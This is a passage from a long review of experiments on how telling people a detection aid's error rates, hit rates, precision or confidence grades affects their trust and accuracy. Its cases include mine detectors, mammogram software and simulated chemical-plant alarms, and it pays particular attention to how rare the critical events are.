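The script wrongly gave 12% and 24% as shares of all trials, when they were shares of the images without a mine. A participant who took it literally would have expected 24 false alarms in the block with the high setting, but 12 of the detector's 57 alarms in that block were false. The published wording also reverses the effect on detection, saying that the detector may find fewer mines at the high setting and more at the low one. The script added that the participant's commander had chosen the setting, so it would be hard to attribute any effect to the number alone.

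People who read the script trusted the detector more (p = 0.04). The script doubled the number of false alarms, so a more accurate idea of the detector's performance is unlikely to be the reason. They may have trusted it more because they felt they knew how it worked, or because an officer seemed to be in charge of it.

The script also kept people's criterion for reporting a mine steady. When the detector gave more alarms, participants without the figure became more willing to report a mine, while those with it hardly changed. Knocton and colleagues consider this a benefit because mines were equally common in both blocks. They are right that someone who weighed the detector's output correctly would report about the same number of mines at either setting.

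But a steady criterion is useful only if it is set at the right level, and a value above 1 is very strict. People working with the detector were right about 82% of the time on average. Since such a strict criterion produces very few false alarms, they must have found only around two-thirds of the mines. The detector alone found 78% at the low setting and 90% at the high one. When half the images contain a mine and missing one could sink a ship, people should be more willing to report mines, so the uninformed group's small shift was arguably an improvement.

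Disclosure did not change sensitivity. On average, people did no better with the detector than in the later of two unaided blocks, when they were right 84% of the time. Knocton and colleagues suggest testing whether stating the detector's precision would work better.

### Stating the hit rate

Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) reached a less favourable conclusion about disclosure in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*. They used the same kind of task as the Warwick experiments on warnings, with red boxes marking suspicious areas in mammograms. About 600 people searched 200 images with one of three versions of the software, and another 44 searched without the software. Twelve of the images (6%) contained a cancer.

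For each version, one group of about 100 people read how well the software performed, for example that the box "will highlight the cancer 83% of the time", and a second group of the same size did not. Both groups read that boxes could be in the wrong place and that cancers could appear without a box, so the comparison group had again received a general warning.

The stated percentage was the software's hit rate. It took no account of the boxes on images without a cancer, which were just as common in every version:

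| | "33%" | "67%" | "83%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers with a box in the right place (of 12) | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Cancers with a box in the wrong place | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Cancers without a box | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Clear images with a box (of 188) | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| Share of boxes that marked a cancer | 7% | 14% | 17% |
| Share of images without a box that were clear | 97% | 99% | 99% |
| Increase in false alarms among people who read the figure (standard deviations) | 0.32 | 0.45 | None |

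Reading the figure did not change the share of cancers people missed (p = 0.90). But it increased their false alarms (p = 0.002), reduced the precision of their reports (p = 0.003), lowered their sensitivity (p = 0.02) and made them more willing to report a cancer (p = 0.005). These effects were small, each accounting for 1% to 2% of the variation in the results. Most of the harm seems to have come from the two lower figures, since people who read "83%" raised no more false alarms than those who read nothing.

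The results don't fit well with Kunar and colleagues' suggestion that knowing the accuracy may have made people trust the software too much and accept its boxes against their own judgement. People should have trusted the software most when they read that it was 83% accurate, yet false alarms rose in every version except that one. If people had accepted more boxes in general, they should also have missed fewer of the cancers that the software marked correctly.

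They also suggest that people who read a low figure made too little use of the software. This fits better, because people who read "33%" or "67%" performed much like those who had no software, while people who used the same two versions without a figure had significantly higher precision than those without software. The people who saw no figure may have benefited from noticing which images had no box. The software put no box on three-quarters of the clear images, and at a base rate of 6%, an image without a box was clear 97% of the time. But someone who reads that the software finds only a third of cancers could easily conclude that a missing box means little.

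This explanation is a guess, because Kunar and colleagues did not measure what people thought of the software. They also did not preregister the study, and they seem to have run the conditions as separate experiments, so small differences between the people they recruited could have affected the results. The figure they tested is also easy to misread when events are rare. Telling people that only one box in six marks a cancer would have been just as transparent and might have had the opposite effect on false alarms.

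Another study of hit rates found neither benefit nor harm. As Du and colleagues describe it, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) had people do three tasks at once, including monitoring an automated system that reset abnormal gauges. People read that the system's reliability was "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%", meaning the share of abnormal readings it corrected. This information did not appear to improve their trust or performance. But the comparison group, which had received no such information, came from a previous study, so other differences between the studies could have hidden an effect.

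### Stating precision or overall accuracy

Results are more encouraging when users get figures they can apply directly. Du and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) in which people used an identification device to tell friendly soldiers from enemies. The device was always right when it identified a soldier as friendly, but a soldier it labelled "unknown" could be friendly, hostile or neutral. Half of the participants learned the predictive value of the "unknown" answer, which had a positive effect on their trust and reliance. The case was unusually simple, because the other answer was never wrong and users had only one number to remember.

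Two other experiments told people an aid's overall accuracy. Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) told operators of four simulated drones how often the automatic target recognition was right. The operators used it more appropriately and performed better. Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) had people look for camouflaged soldiers in 200 slides, then told half of them how many errors their aid had made in total. That half rated the aid more favourably. Perhaps the errors had stuck in their memory and made the aid seem worse than it was until they saw the total.

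The wording of an overall figure may matter less, since "20% wrong" and "80% correct" did not have reliably different effects in Vicente and Matute's experiment. Whether the figure surprises people seems to matter more. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 545 people who read transcripts of a 1950s American television show. In each transcript, three contestants claimed to be the same person, and two were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. They could win a three-dollar bonus if their final guess for a randomly chosen transcript was right.

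The AI was right about one, two or three of the five transcripts, depending on the group. Half of the participants learned this before deciding whether to switch:

| AI's accuracy | People who did not know it | People who knew it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Did worse than on their own | Did not do worse |
| 40% | No significant change | No improvement |
| 60% | Did better than on their own | Did better than on their own |

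The figure didn't change how much people relied on the best AI, but it stopped them from being misled by the worst. People who weren't given the figure overestimated how many of the poorer AIs' guesses had been right.

Bhattacharya and colleagues explain these results with a simple model in which s is the user's own accuracy, a is the AI's accuracy and e is the accuracy the user expects from the AI. Users follow the AI if e > s when they aren't told its accuracy, and if a > s when they are. Stating the AI's accuracy therefore changes their decision only if s lies between a and e. It either stops them from following an AI that is worse than they are (a < s < e) or leads them to follow one that is better (e < s < a). In both cases, their accuracy rises by the difference between a and s.

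For example, a user who is right 35% of the time and expects the AI to be right 50% of the time will follow the AI. If they learn that it is right only 20% of the time, they will rely on their own judgment instead, which raises their accuracy from 20% to 35%. Learning that the AI is right 60% of the time doesn't change their accuracy, because they would have followed it anyway.

The model assumes that people know their own accuracy and act on how it compares with the AI's, which they often don't. The students in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments knew that their aid was right 93% of the time and still gave it too little weight. The model also leaves out checking, because people in it can only keep their own guess or take the AI's. A person who can check an alarm may benefit from a stated error rate even if it would never lead them to follow every alarm or ignore them all.

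The conditions were also unusually favourable to disclosure. The figure described exactly the five transcripts that the participant saw, unlike a figure from a product test. An AI that is right 20% of the time is worse than a random choice between three contestants, so people who expected competent advice had a lot to learn from the figure. Each transcript also contained exactly one truthful contestant, so participants had no base rate to take into account.

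### What if the figure is wrong?

A stated rate can be wrong even if the manufacturer measured it honestly, because precision changes with the base rate and detectors may work less well on unfamiliar data. Barg-Walkow and Rogers, in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, studied what happens when people start with a false figure. Participants did two tasks at once with an aid that was right 75% of the time. Depending on their group, they read that the aid was right 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. One experiment lasted two days and the other lasted four.

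At first, people expected the accuracy they had read about. After the first day, the estimates of those who had read the inflated figure no longer differed from the aid's actual reliability. Those who had read "60%" kept underestimating it until the end of both experiments. However, the groups showed few differences in how they used the aid, and their use generally stayed the same or increased as they got to know it.

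The low figure may have had a lasting effect because experience alone tends to leave people somewhat too sceptical of a good alarm, as it did in the chemical-plant and flight simulations. This tendency would bring people's estimates down to about the right level after an inflated figure, but do little to raise them after one that was too low.

*Understanding Technology Acceptance* (Mayer, Rogers and Fisk, 2009) describes a similar pattern for less precise statements. Younger and older adults received packages and dispatched trucks in a simulated warehouse, after being given different descriptions of an automated aid. Even subtle differences in the descriptions changed how much people depended on the aid. The effect persisted through some of the aid's early successes and failures but disappeared with longer use, as people began to respond to the errors they saw when the alarm sounded. Older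 adults tended to comply with the aid and rely on its silence more than younger adults did.

A false figure can still be harmful. Users soon notice when an aid is wrong a quarter of the time. Someone who expects 90% accuracy should see about four errors in 40 cases, but with Barg-Walkow and Rogers's aid they would see about ten. An inflated claim about how many rare events an alarm catches could go uncorrected for years, because users may never hear about the ones it missed.

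Flattering descriptions of an aid can also lead users to make mistakes before they have enough experience to judge it for themselves. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss had 41 students look for targets in radar images with help from an aid. Some students read that the aid was highly advanced and had superior test scores, while others read that it was obsolete and had inferior scores, but it performed the same for both groups. The description made no significant difference when the images were clear. But when the images were poor and the aid was 50% confident that a target was present, students told that the aid was advanced reported a target in 68% of the images without one, compared with 58% for students told that it was obsolete. Students received feedback after every decision, but each made only 192 decisions, in about an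 hour.

### How quickly does experience correct a belief?

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how fast people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy change. Its 240 participants used a simulated AI for ten rounds each of grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on the picture questions. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or leave it to the AI, saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. They were never given an accuracy figure, so the experiment tests learning from experience, not the effect of stating an error rate.

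To judge whether people changed their minds enough, Biswas and colleagues needed to know how firmly they held their first belief. They modelled this belief as if it came from a number of earlier cases, n₀. After t outcomes, Bayes' theorem requires the estimate to change by

(f − m) / (n₀ + t)

where m is the previous estimate and f is 1 if the AI was right this time and 0 if it was wrong. The more cases a belief is worth, the less each new one should move it. To find n₀, they asked people what they would believe if the AI's next answer turned out right and what they would believe if it turned out wrong. Someone who would go from 80% to 82% after one correct answer is treating their belief as worth nine earlier cases, because (1 − 0.80) / (9 + 1) = 0.02.

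People changed their estimates in the right direction, but only by about half as much as this formula requires given their own answers (a ratio of 0.52). The main analysis excluded many people's answers for being inconsistent, but including more of them gave similar ratios of 0.47 to 0.49.

Suppose someone reads that an aid is 90% accurate and gives this figure as much weight as seeing ten cases, but the aid is right only 75% of the time. After they see 20 cases, 15 of them correct, their estimate should be (9 + 15) / 30, or 80%. Someone who adjusted their estimate only half as much would still put it at 85%.

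This can be consistent with the sharp loss of trust that Dzindolet and colleagues found after people had seen an aid make errors. Someone who expected near perfection can lose a lot of trust after several errors, even if they react only half as much as they should. Barg-Walkow and Rogers's experiments lasted for days, so even slow learners had time to notice that 90% was too high.

People who expected the AI to be accurate let it answer more often, while those who were confident in their own ability let it answer less often. The lie-detection model assumes that people make roughly this comparison between the AI's ability and their own, but Wiczorek and Meyer found no such role for self-confidence in their experiment with faulty products.

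Participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy also carried over from one task to the next. If a participant's last estimate in one task was ten points higher, their first estimate in the next was about three points higher, even though the AI's accuracy in the two tasks was unrelated. A system that does well at one thing often does well at others, so Biswas and colleagues are too strict in regarding any carry-over as irrational. The finding still suggests that a high accuracy figure for one function of a monitoring system could make users trust its other functions too much.

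One proposal is for systems to display a running record of how many recent answers proved correct and how many cases the record covers. Users could correct an outdated figure faster with this record than from memory, but it can cover only cases that somebody checks. A hospital that follows up every alarm could show staff how many of the last hundred were real. To show how often the absence of an alarm was correct, it would also have to examine patients for whom no alarm had sounded.

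## Does disclosure work differently when critical events are rare?

Most of these studies used a single base rate, ranging from 6% in one experiment on mammograms to 50% in the search for mines. None can show whether the same notice works differently when events are rare. That would take an experiment with four groups, where people either know or don't know about the alarm's errors and watch for either common or rare events. No published experiment appears to have done this and reported recall and precision.

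Researchers have paid little attention even to how the base rate affects people who work with an aid. Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett, in *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, found so little earlier work that they turned to studies of people working alone. In their own experiment, people made quick judgements with and without an aid, at an equal and a low base rate. The aid raised people's sensitivity but slowed them down, and the results depended heavily on which display they used first. The experiment did not vary what people knew about the aid's errors.

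### Why the base rate should matter

Suppose a notice says that the example alarm, with its recall of 90% and false alarm rate of 10%, is "90% accurate". This is true at every base rate. But a user may take it to mean that every alarm has a 90% chance of being real and every silence a 90% chance of being right:

| Base rate | Alarms that are real | User's estimate of alarms | Silences that are right | User's estimate of silences | Errors in 1,000 cases |
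|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | Correct | 90% | Correct | 50 false alarms, 50 misses |
| 10% | 50% | 40 points too high | 98.8% | 9 points too low | 90 false alarms, 10 misses |
| 1% | 8.3% | 82 points too high | 99.9% | 10 points too low | 99 false alarms, 1 miss |

A disclosure that informs some users badly misleads those monitoring for rare events. It makes alarms seem far more reliable to them than they are, and the absence of an alarm slightly less reliable than it is.

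Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, argue that people who follow an AI too readily are often showing *base-rate neglect*, which means giving too little weight to how common something is. People may assume beforehand that an event is as likely as not, or they may mistake the system's recall for the chance that its alarm is right. Both mistakes lead to an estimate of 90% for the example alarm. For the detector in the simulated chemical plant, with its recall of 80% and false alarm rate of 40%, the first would give 67% and the second 80%. An experiment could therefore tell the two mistakes apart, but Mikhaylova and colleagues did not run one. People may also follow an AI too readily for other reasons, such as the effort of checking.

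The evidence that people make these mistakes is stronger for medical tests. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which physicians had to estimate the chance that a positive result was right. Physicians instead gave the test's sensitivity (its recall), or the difference between its sensitivity and its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears).

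A general warning may do little to correct this. According to research that Mikhaylova and colleagues cite, people who learn that their evidence is unreliable become less sure of their conclusion but don't move it towards the base rate. A user might lower their estimate of the example alarm's precision from 95% to 85%. The new estimate would be about as close to the truth as the old one at a base rate of 50%, but still about ten times too high at a base rate of 1%.

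The kind of error the warning refers to also depends on the base rate. When half of all cases are events, half of the alarm's errors are misses, so the warning gives users as much reason to check cases it didn't flag as to doubt its alarms. When only 1% of cases are events, nearly all of its errors are false alarms, so the warning is mainly a reason to doubt alarms.

### The same strong warning at two base rates

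The closest thing to the missing experiment is a pair of the Warwick experiments on warnings, the second and third in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023). In both, one group received a warning to ignore the software's boxes and the other received praise for the boxes, but the share of mammograms with a cancer differed between the experiments.

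| | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a cancer | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Cancers with a box in the right place | 60 | 60 |
| Cancers with a box in the wrong place | 20 | 20 |
| Clear images with a box | 25 of 100 | 225 of 900 |
| Share of boxes that marked a cancer | 57% | 20% |
| Share of images without a box that were clear | 79% | 97% |
| Misses in the warned group | Fewer when the box was in the wrong place (0.69 standard deviations) | No significant difference |
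| False alarms on clear images with a box, in the warned group | Fewer (0.72 standard deviations) | Fewer (0.96 standard deviations) |
| Criterion of the warned group, averaged over all images | No significant difference | Stricter |

Kunar and Watson did not test whether the effects in the two experiments differed, so their results do not show that warnings prevent misses only when cancers are common. The effects on false alarms are also too close to tell apart with about 20 people in each group. If a warning reduced misses by 0.69 standard deviations at one base rate and not at all at the other, an experiment would need about 66 people in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

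The two experiments differed in more than the base rate. Experiment 3 was five times as long as Experiment 2 and gave people 15 seconds per image instead of ten. In both experiments, one group was told that the software's boxes were often wrong. The share that were wrong was 43% in Experiment 2 and 80% in Experiment 3. The other group read praise of the software, which was less deserved in Experiment 3 and so may have done more harm there.

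Even if a warning had the same effect on each kind of image, its effect on the totals would depend on the base rate. Suppose it prevented one error in every ten images where a box was misleading. For every 200 images, this would prevent two misses and 2.5 false reports at the 50% base rate, but only 0.4 misses and 4.5 false reports at the 10% base rate. When events are rare, the warning would mostly improve precision, simply because there are more false alarms for users to correct.

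However, rarity alone doesn't determine the direction of the effect. In Kunar and colleagues' experiment on stated hit rates, 6% of the images contained a cancer, and disclosure increased false alarms instead of reducing them. The strong warning was that many boxes were wrong, which is the main problem when cancers are rare, but the stated hit rate didn't cover boxes on clear images.

### People miss more events when events are rare

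People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as easy to see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this *low-prevalence effect* in 2005, and Kunar and Watson report that many attempts to reduce it have failed. They explain it with a model in which people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and become less willing to report a target.

Becoming less willing to report a target isn't necessarily irrational. If misses and false reports are equally bad, a person working alone makes the fewest errors by reporting a case only when the evidence is at least (1 − b)/b times as likely to come from an event as from a harmless case, where b is the base rate. In terms of the criterion, and with normally distributed evidence, this is

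c = ln[(1 − b)/b] / d′

The person in the earlier examples accepts 90% of events and 10% of harmless cases, which gives a d′ of 2.56. At a base rate of 50%, the criterion that minimizes this person's errors is 0. At 10%, it is 2.20/2.56, or 0.86. In 1,000 cases with 100 events, this stricter criterion reduces false reports from 90 to 15 but raises misses from 10 to 34. Total errors fall by about half, and recall falls from 90% to 66%. At a base rate of 1%, someone who minimizes errors in this way finds only about three events in ten, which is a poor result if a miss is much worse than a false report.

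In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous ones. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. When more of the cells were cancerous, students missed a smaller share of them but raised false alarms more often. The students knew the share of cancerous cells before each block and received no feedback during the main part of the experiments. Knowing how rare cancerous cells were didn't prevent the high miss rate, and may have contributed to it.

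Epping and colleagues took the majority answer of seven students for each image. This reduced most kinds of error but increased misses at the lowest base rate, when 10% of the cells were cancerous. If each person independently has a chance p of recognising an event, the majority of three people is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is lower than p when p is below a half. Majority votes therefore give little protection against a bias that everyone shares.

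### A field experiment on labelling rare events

Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. People received feedback on the third of the images that had known answers. The rest were the images that needed labels, and in every contest 20% of these showed a cancerous cell. The share of feedback images showing a cancerous cell was 20% in some contests and 50% in others.

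When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, people missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the images they were labelling and wrongly reported cancer in about 10% to 15% of the others. The midpoints of these ranges give a recall of about 63% and a precision of about 56%. When half of the feedback images were cancerous, misses fell and false alarms rose, which brought the two error rates much closer together. The feedback therefore changed how people judged images they got no feedback on. However, the additional cancerous feedback images also raised the share of cancerous cells among all the images people saw from 20% to 30%, which could account for part of the shift.

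Some people gave a probability for each image instead of a yes or no. Epping and colleagues used the images with known answers to correct these probabilities, first for each person and then again after averaging the answers of nine people. In the contests with 20% feedback, the corrected averages missed only about 9% of cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 3% of the others, and about 88% of the cells they flagged were cancerous. People's judgements evidently contained much of the information needed to find the rare cells, although their individual yes-or-no answers missed more than a third of them.

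These people had no alarm, so the experiment doesn't test disclosure, but it is relevant to training people who use one. Practice with many events makes them less likely to overlook rare ones, but it also leads them to overestimate the alarm's precision. After practising with the example alarm at a base rate of 50%, they would expect nine alarms in ten to be real. Their trainers would have to tell them that the alarm will be right much less often at work.

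### How an alarm changes the search

An alarm can partly offset the low-prevalence effect by showing people where to look. In simulated mammograms, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that correct prompts reduced missed cancers, but people missed a large share of cancers when the prompts were wrong. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) found that people missed fewer cancers, with no increase in false alarms, if they searched the image before seeing the software's prompts.

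The alarm also divides the cases into two groups with very different base rates. With the example alarm and an overall base rate of 10%, half of the cases with an alarm are events, but only 1.2% of the silent cases are. Events are no longer rare for someone checking alarms, but they are even rarer than before for someone checking silent cases, who should therefore show a stronger low-prevalence effect. This means a warning should do more to get people to reject false alarms than to find missed events, as in Kunar and Watson's third experiment.

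### What should happen in the four groups?

The example alarm illustrates the effects of different responses to disclosure at each base rate. The comparison assumes that users who don't know about the alarm's errors follow every alarm. It also assumes that users who check cases have a d′ of 2.56, make errors independently of the alarm, and use the criterion that minimizes errors in the group of cases they check. These assumptions account for the stricter criterion for rare events, but not the tendency to stop searching sooner.

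| User's response | Recall at 50% | Precision at 50% | Recall at 10% | Precision at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not told: follows every alarm | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Told: believes 90% of alarms are real and follows them all | 90% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Told: acts at random on the same share of alarms as are real | 81% | 90% | 45% | 50% |
| Told: checks every alarm | 89% | 96% | 81% | 90% |
| Told: follows every alarm and checks every silence | 97% | 89% | 93% | 51% |

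If base-rate neglect leads people to misread "90% accurate", the notice doesn't change their decisions, and they follow every alarm whether critical events are rare or common. Their beliefs about how likely an alarm is to be correct are wrong only when events are rare. An experiment would have to measure those beliefs to find a difference between the base rates.

If disclosure leads people to distrust alarms they can't check, it does much more harm when events are rare. Probability matching, which means responding to alarms only as often as they are correct, lowers recall by nine points at a base rate of 50%, but by 45 points at 10%. It doesn't change precision at either base rate.

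If disclosure leads people to check alarms, precision rises by 40 percentage points and recall falls by nine when events are rare. When events are common, precision rises by only six points and recall falls by one. Both changes are much larger at a base rate of 1%, where precision rises from 8% to 81% and recall falls from 90% to 57%. Users who consider a miss much worse than a false report would do better with a more lenient criterion than this calculation assumes.

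Checking silent cases, by contrast, helps more when events are common. It raises recall by seven points when events are common and by three when they are rare, even though the user then has to check 820 silent cases instead of 500. At a base rate of 1%, it raises recall by less than one point. So if disclosure prompts checking at all, it should mainly improve precision when events are rare, and recall should be easier to improve when events are common.

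The effect of a notice also depends on how users were responding to alarms before they read it. When critical events are rare, users may already be ignoring some alarms because so many have been false. An experiment would therefore have to measure their responses before and after the notice.

### Would it help to state the base rate?

Few users would calculate an alarm's precision at work, even if they knew the base rate. *Natural frequencies* make the calculation easier by giving counts of cases instead of percentages. For the example alarm at a base rate of 1%, a notice could state that in 1,000 cases there are 108 alarms, of which 9 are real, and 892 silences, of which 1 is a missed event. Users can then see without calculating that most alarms are false.

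Natural frequencies should help most when events are rare, because the usual figures are most misleading then. If someone believes that 90% of alarms are real, telling them "450 of 500 alarms are real" at a base rate of 50% doesn't change their estimate, but telling them "9 of 108" at a base rate of 1% lowers it by 82 points. Von Felten and colleagues note that researchers have proposed natural frequencies to reduce base-rate neglect, but that some versions still require mental arithmetic. They also cite studies in which icon arrays, which show each case as a small symbol, reduced base-rate neglect and improved judgements of medical risk.

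It is still unclear whether either format helps people use an alarm. In the closest study, by Du and colleagues, participants scored higher with predictive values than with hit and correct rejection rates, but they did not detect threats more accurately. The study also used percentages at a single base rate.

Stating the base rate by itself could reduce recall. It may stop people from overestimating the alarm, but it also gives them a reason to demand stronger evidence when they search for themselves. The students in Epping and colleagues' reanalysis knew that only 10% of the cells were cancerous, and they missed half of the cancerous ones. There was no comparison group that didn't know the base rate, so we can't tell how many they would have missed anyway.

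People may also give too little weight to a base rate. von Felten and colleagues gave 46 people in the UK lists of symptoms and asked whether each patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They told participants that colds are the most prevalent human disease, that influenza is common, and that dengue is "very rare", with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. Participants made a first diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and could then change their answer.

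von Felten and colleagues conclude that people did not neglect the base rate of dengue, because they initially chose it less often than a cold (an odds ratio of 0.63). But their regression results imply that dengue still made up about a quarter of the first diagnoses. The symptoms fitted all three diseases, so someone who took "very rare" seriously would almost never have chosen it. The instructions may have had some influence, but there was no group without them.

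The AI's advice also affected how often people chose dengue. Everyone used two versions of the AI, one trained on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases and one trained mostly on dengue cases. By the same calculation, advice from the balanced AI lowered the share of dengue diagnoses from about 25% to 22%, while advice from the dengue-heavy AI raised it from 25% to 34%. With the dengue-heavy AI, people's first answers also shifted towards dengue as the task went on.

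von Felten and colleagues see this as a human bias and an AI bias reinforcing each other. Their design leaves room for another explanation, because the cases for the dengue-heavy AI also included more dengue. Choosing dengue more often was thus partly correct for the patients people actually saw, even though it contradicted the instructions. People also rarely followed this AI when it was right and they had been wrong. They switched to its advice in only 12% of such cases, compared with 55% for the balanced AI. Half of the advice from each version was wrong, and nobody knew how the versions differed, so the experiment doesn't show whether disclosure would have helped.

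Mikhaylova and colleagues propose letting the software do the calculation. In their prototype, users first estimate the probability of an event themselves. They then see the AI's suggestion and its reliability, followed by the combined probability, and can move a slider to see how much their own estimate affects it. Mikhaylova and colleagues have not yet tested the prototype with users. The calculation, however, treats the user's estimate and the AI's suggestion as separate evidence. If a user has looked at an image and estimates 50%, an alarm from the example system would raise the result to 90%, which is too high if the same shadow on the image misled both the user and the AI.

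A frank notice about very low precision could discourage people from making worthwhile checks. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes a trial in which an AI flagged 1,345 mammograms for an extra look by experienced readers. They called back 55 women for further tests, and 11 of them had cancer, so fewer than one flag in 100 led to a diagnosis. An average reading takes 59 seconds, and about 90% of the extra readings took no longer than that. At 59 seconds each, all 1,345 would take about 22 hours, or two hours for each additional cancer found. Telling the readers that "11 of 1,345 flags led to a cancer diagnosis" would be accurate, but they should also know that those 11 cancers were additional ones.

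### Why test results don't carry over

Developers often test a system on a set with many more events than it will meet in use. Even if its recall and false alarm rate stay the same, its precision won't. To convert precision from a base rate of b₁ to one of b₂, express it as odds and multiply:

new odds = old odds × [b₂/(1 − b₂)] / [b₁/(1 − b₁)]

On a balanced test set, the example alarm has a precision of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. At a base rate of 1%, the odds are multiplied by 1/99, so they fall to 1 to 11 and the precision falls to 8.3%. The conversion needs only the old precision and the two base rates, so a supplier could easily provide a table for different settings. But the result will be wrong if the system recognises events less well in the new setting, for example because the test set contained unusually obvious cases.

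When critical events become rarer, an AI's overall accuracy can rise while its precision falls. Mass General Brigham's *Project 3 Example*, the registration of an experiment on human-AI collaboration, specifies a simulated AI with a d′ of 2.2 and a criterion of 0.5, which gives a recall of 73% and a false alarm rate of 5.5%. When half the cases are bad, the AI is right in 84% of cases, and its precision is 93%, meaning that 93% of the cases it classifies as bad are bad. When only 10% of cases are bad, its accuracy rises to 92%, but its precision falls to 60%. A user who saw only the accuracy figures would think the AI worked better where bad cases were rare.

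This AI acted as a second reader. People first decided whether an array of coloured shapes was "bad", and the AI alerted them only if its own classification differed. According to the registration, people in earlier experiments did better with such an AI than alone when half the cases were bad, but significantly worse than alone when 10% were. The researchers expected the AI's low precision to explain this and planned to test four base rates with 12 people. They did not plan to vary what people knew about the AI.

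The value of an objection depends on both the base rate and what the AI objects to. Suppose the person accepts 90% of bad cases and 10% of good ones, and makes errors independently of the AI's:

| AI's objection | Correct at a 50% base rate | Correct at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| "You missed a bad case" | 60% | 14% |
| "This case is not bad" | 28% | 78% |

This person should usually accept the first kind of objection and reject the second when the base rate is 50%, but do the opposite when it is 10%. They can't work this out from a single accuracy figure, and people who learned to use the AI at one base rate would have the wrong rule for the other.

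An accuracy figure can also mislead in the other direction when the test set contains too many events of one kind. von Felten and colleagues' dengue-heavy AI was right about 95.0% of the cases in its training set, but only 73.2% in a test set with equal numbers of the three diseases. Systems usually do better on cases they have already seen, which can explain part of such a gap, but the balanced AI's accuracy barely fell (from 82.8% to 81.9%). About 90% of the training cases were dengue, so a program that always answered "dengue" would have scored about 90% on that set, 33% on the balanced one, and close to zero in a country where almost nobody has dengue.

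## Does it help if each alarm shows how sure the system is?

A stated error rate can give people a reason to doubt a system's alarms, but it doesn't show which ones to doubt. If each alarm also shows an estimate of how likely it is to be correct, people can act on one immediately, check another and perhaps ignore a third.

Detectors usually compute how suspicious a case looks, but an ordinary alarm sounds the same whether the case passes its threshold by a little or a lot. A *likelihood alarm*, which Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed in 1988, has additional thresholds, so its signal also shows roughly how suspicious the case looks. For example, a yellow light might mean that a product is possibly faulty, and a red light that it is faulty.

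### How grading splits the alarms

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, used one detector (d′ of 1.7) with two, three or four stages, including the green light for "no fault". Of every 100 containers it inspected, 30 were faulty. The precision they give for each signal implies these counts:

| Version | Signal | Times shown | Real faults | Precision |
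|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain alarm | Red | 68 | 29 | 43% |
| Three stages | Red | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| | Yellow | 52 | 15 | 29% |
| Four stages | Red | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| | Amber | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| | Yellow | 34 | 6 | 18% |

Every version flags the same 68 containers and misses the same fault. Grading alarms by how sure the system is only sorts the flagged containers into groups with high and low precision.

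The lowest grade can mislead. In the four-stage version, a yellow light came with the message that the molecular weight was "potentially too high". But only 18% of the containers with a yellow light were faulty, compared with 30% of all containers, so a yellow light was weak evidence that a container was fine.

### Plain and graded alarms in the chemical plant

Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, compared the plain and three-stage alarms in the simulated chemical plant. Sixty people repaired faulty containers and ordered supplies, and half of them could open an image to check a container. Everyone had received a general warning but no figures, and had practised on 60 containers with feedback.

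| | Plain alarm | Graded alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Could not check: acted on | 67% of alarms | 99% of red, 31% of yellow |
| Could check: acted without checking | 1% of alarms | 63% of red, 1% of yellow |
| Could check: checked first | 92% of alarms | 37% of red, 92% of yellow |

When people couldn't check, those with the graded alarm made significantly fewer wrong decisions. Wiczorek and Manzey write that these users made fewer errors of both kinds, but the response rates suggest that only false reports fell. People had only the signal to judge by, so within each grade they could only choose at random. On that assumption, users of the plain alarm repaired about 19 of the 30 faulty containers and 26 good ones. Users of the graded alarm repaired about as many faulty containers but only 13 good ones. The team's precision rose from 43% to 58%, while its recall stayed between 60% and 65%.

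Recall didn't improve because half of all the faults came with a yellow light, and people ignored most yellow lights. Grading had moved the cry-wolf effect to the yellow lights without removing it. Ignoring them was reasonable in this game, where players lost two points for either a miss or a needless repair. If a miss had been more than about two and a half times as bad as a needless repair, people should have acted on every yellow light too, and the graded alarm would have encouraged the wrong choice.

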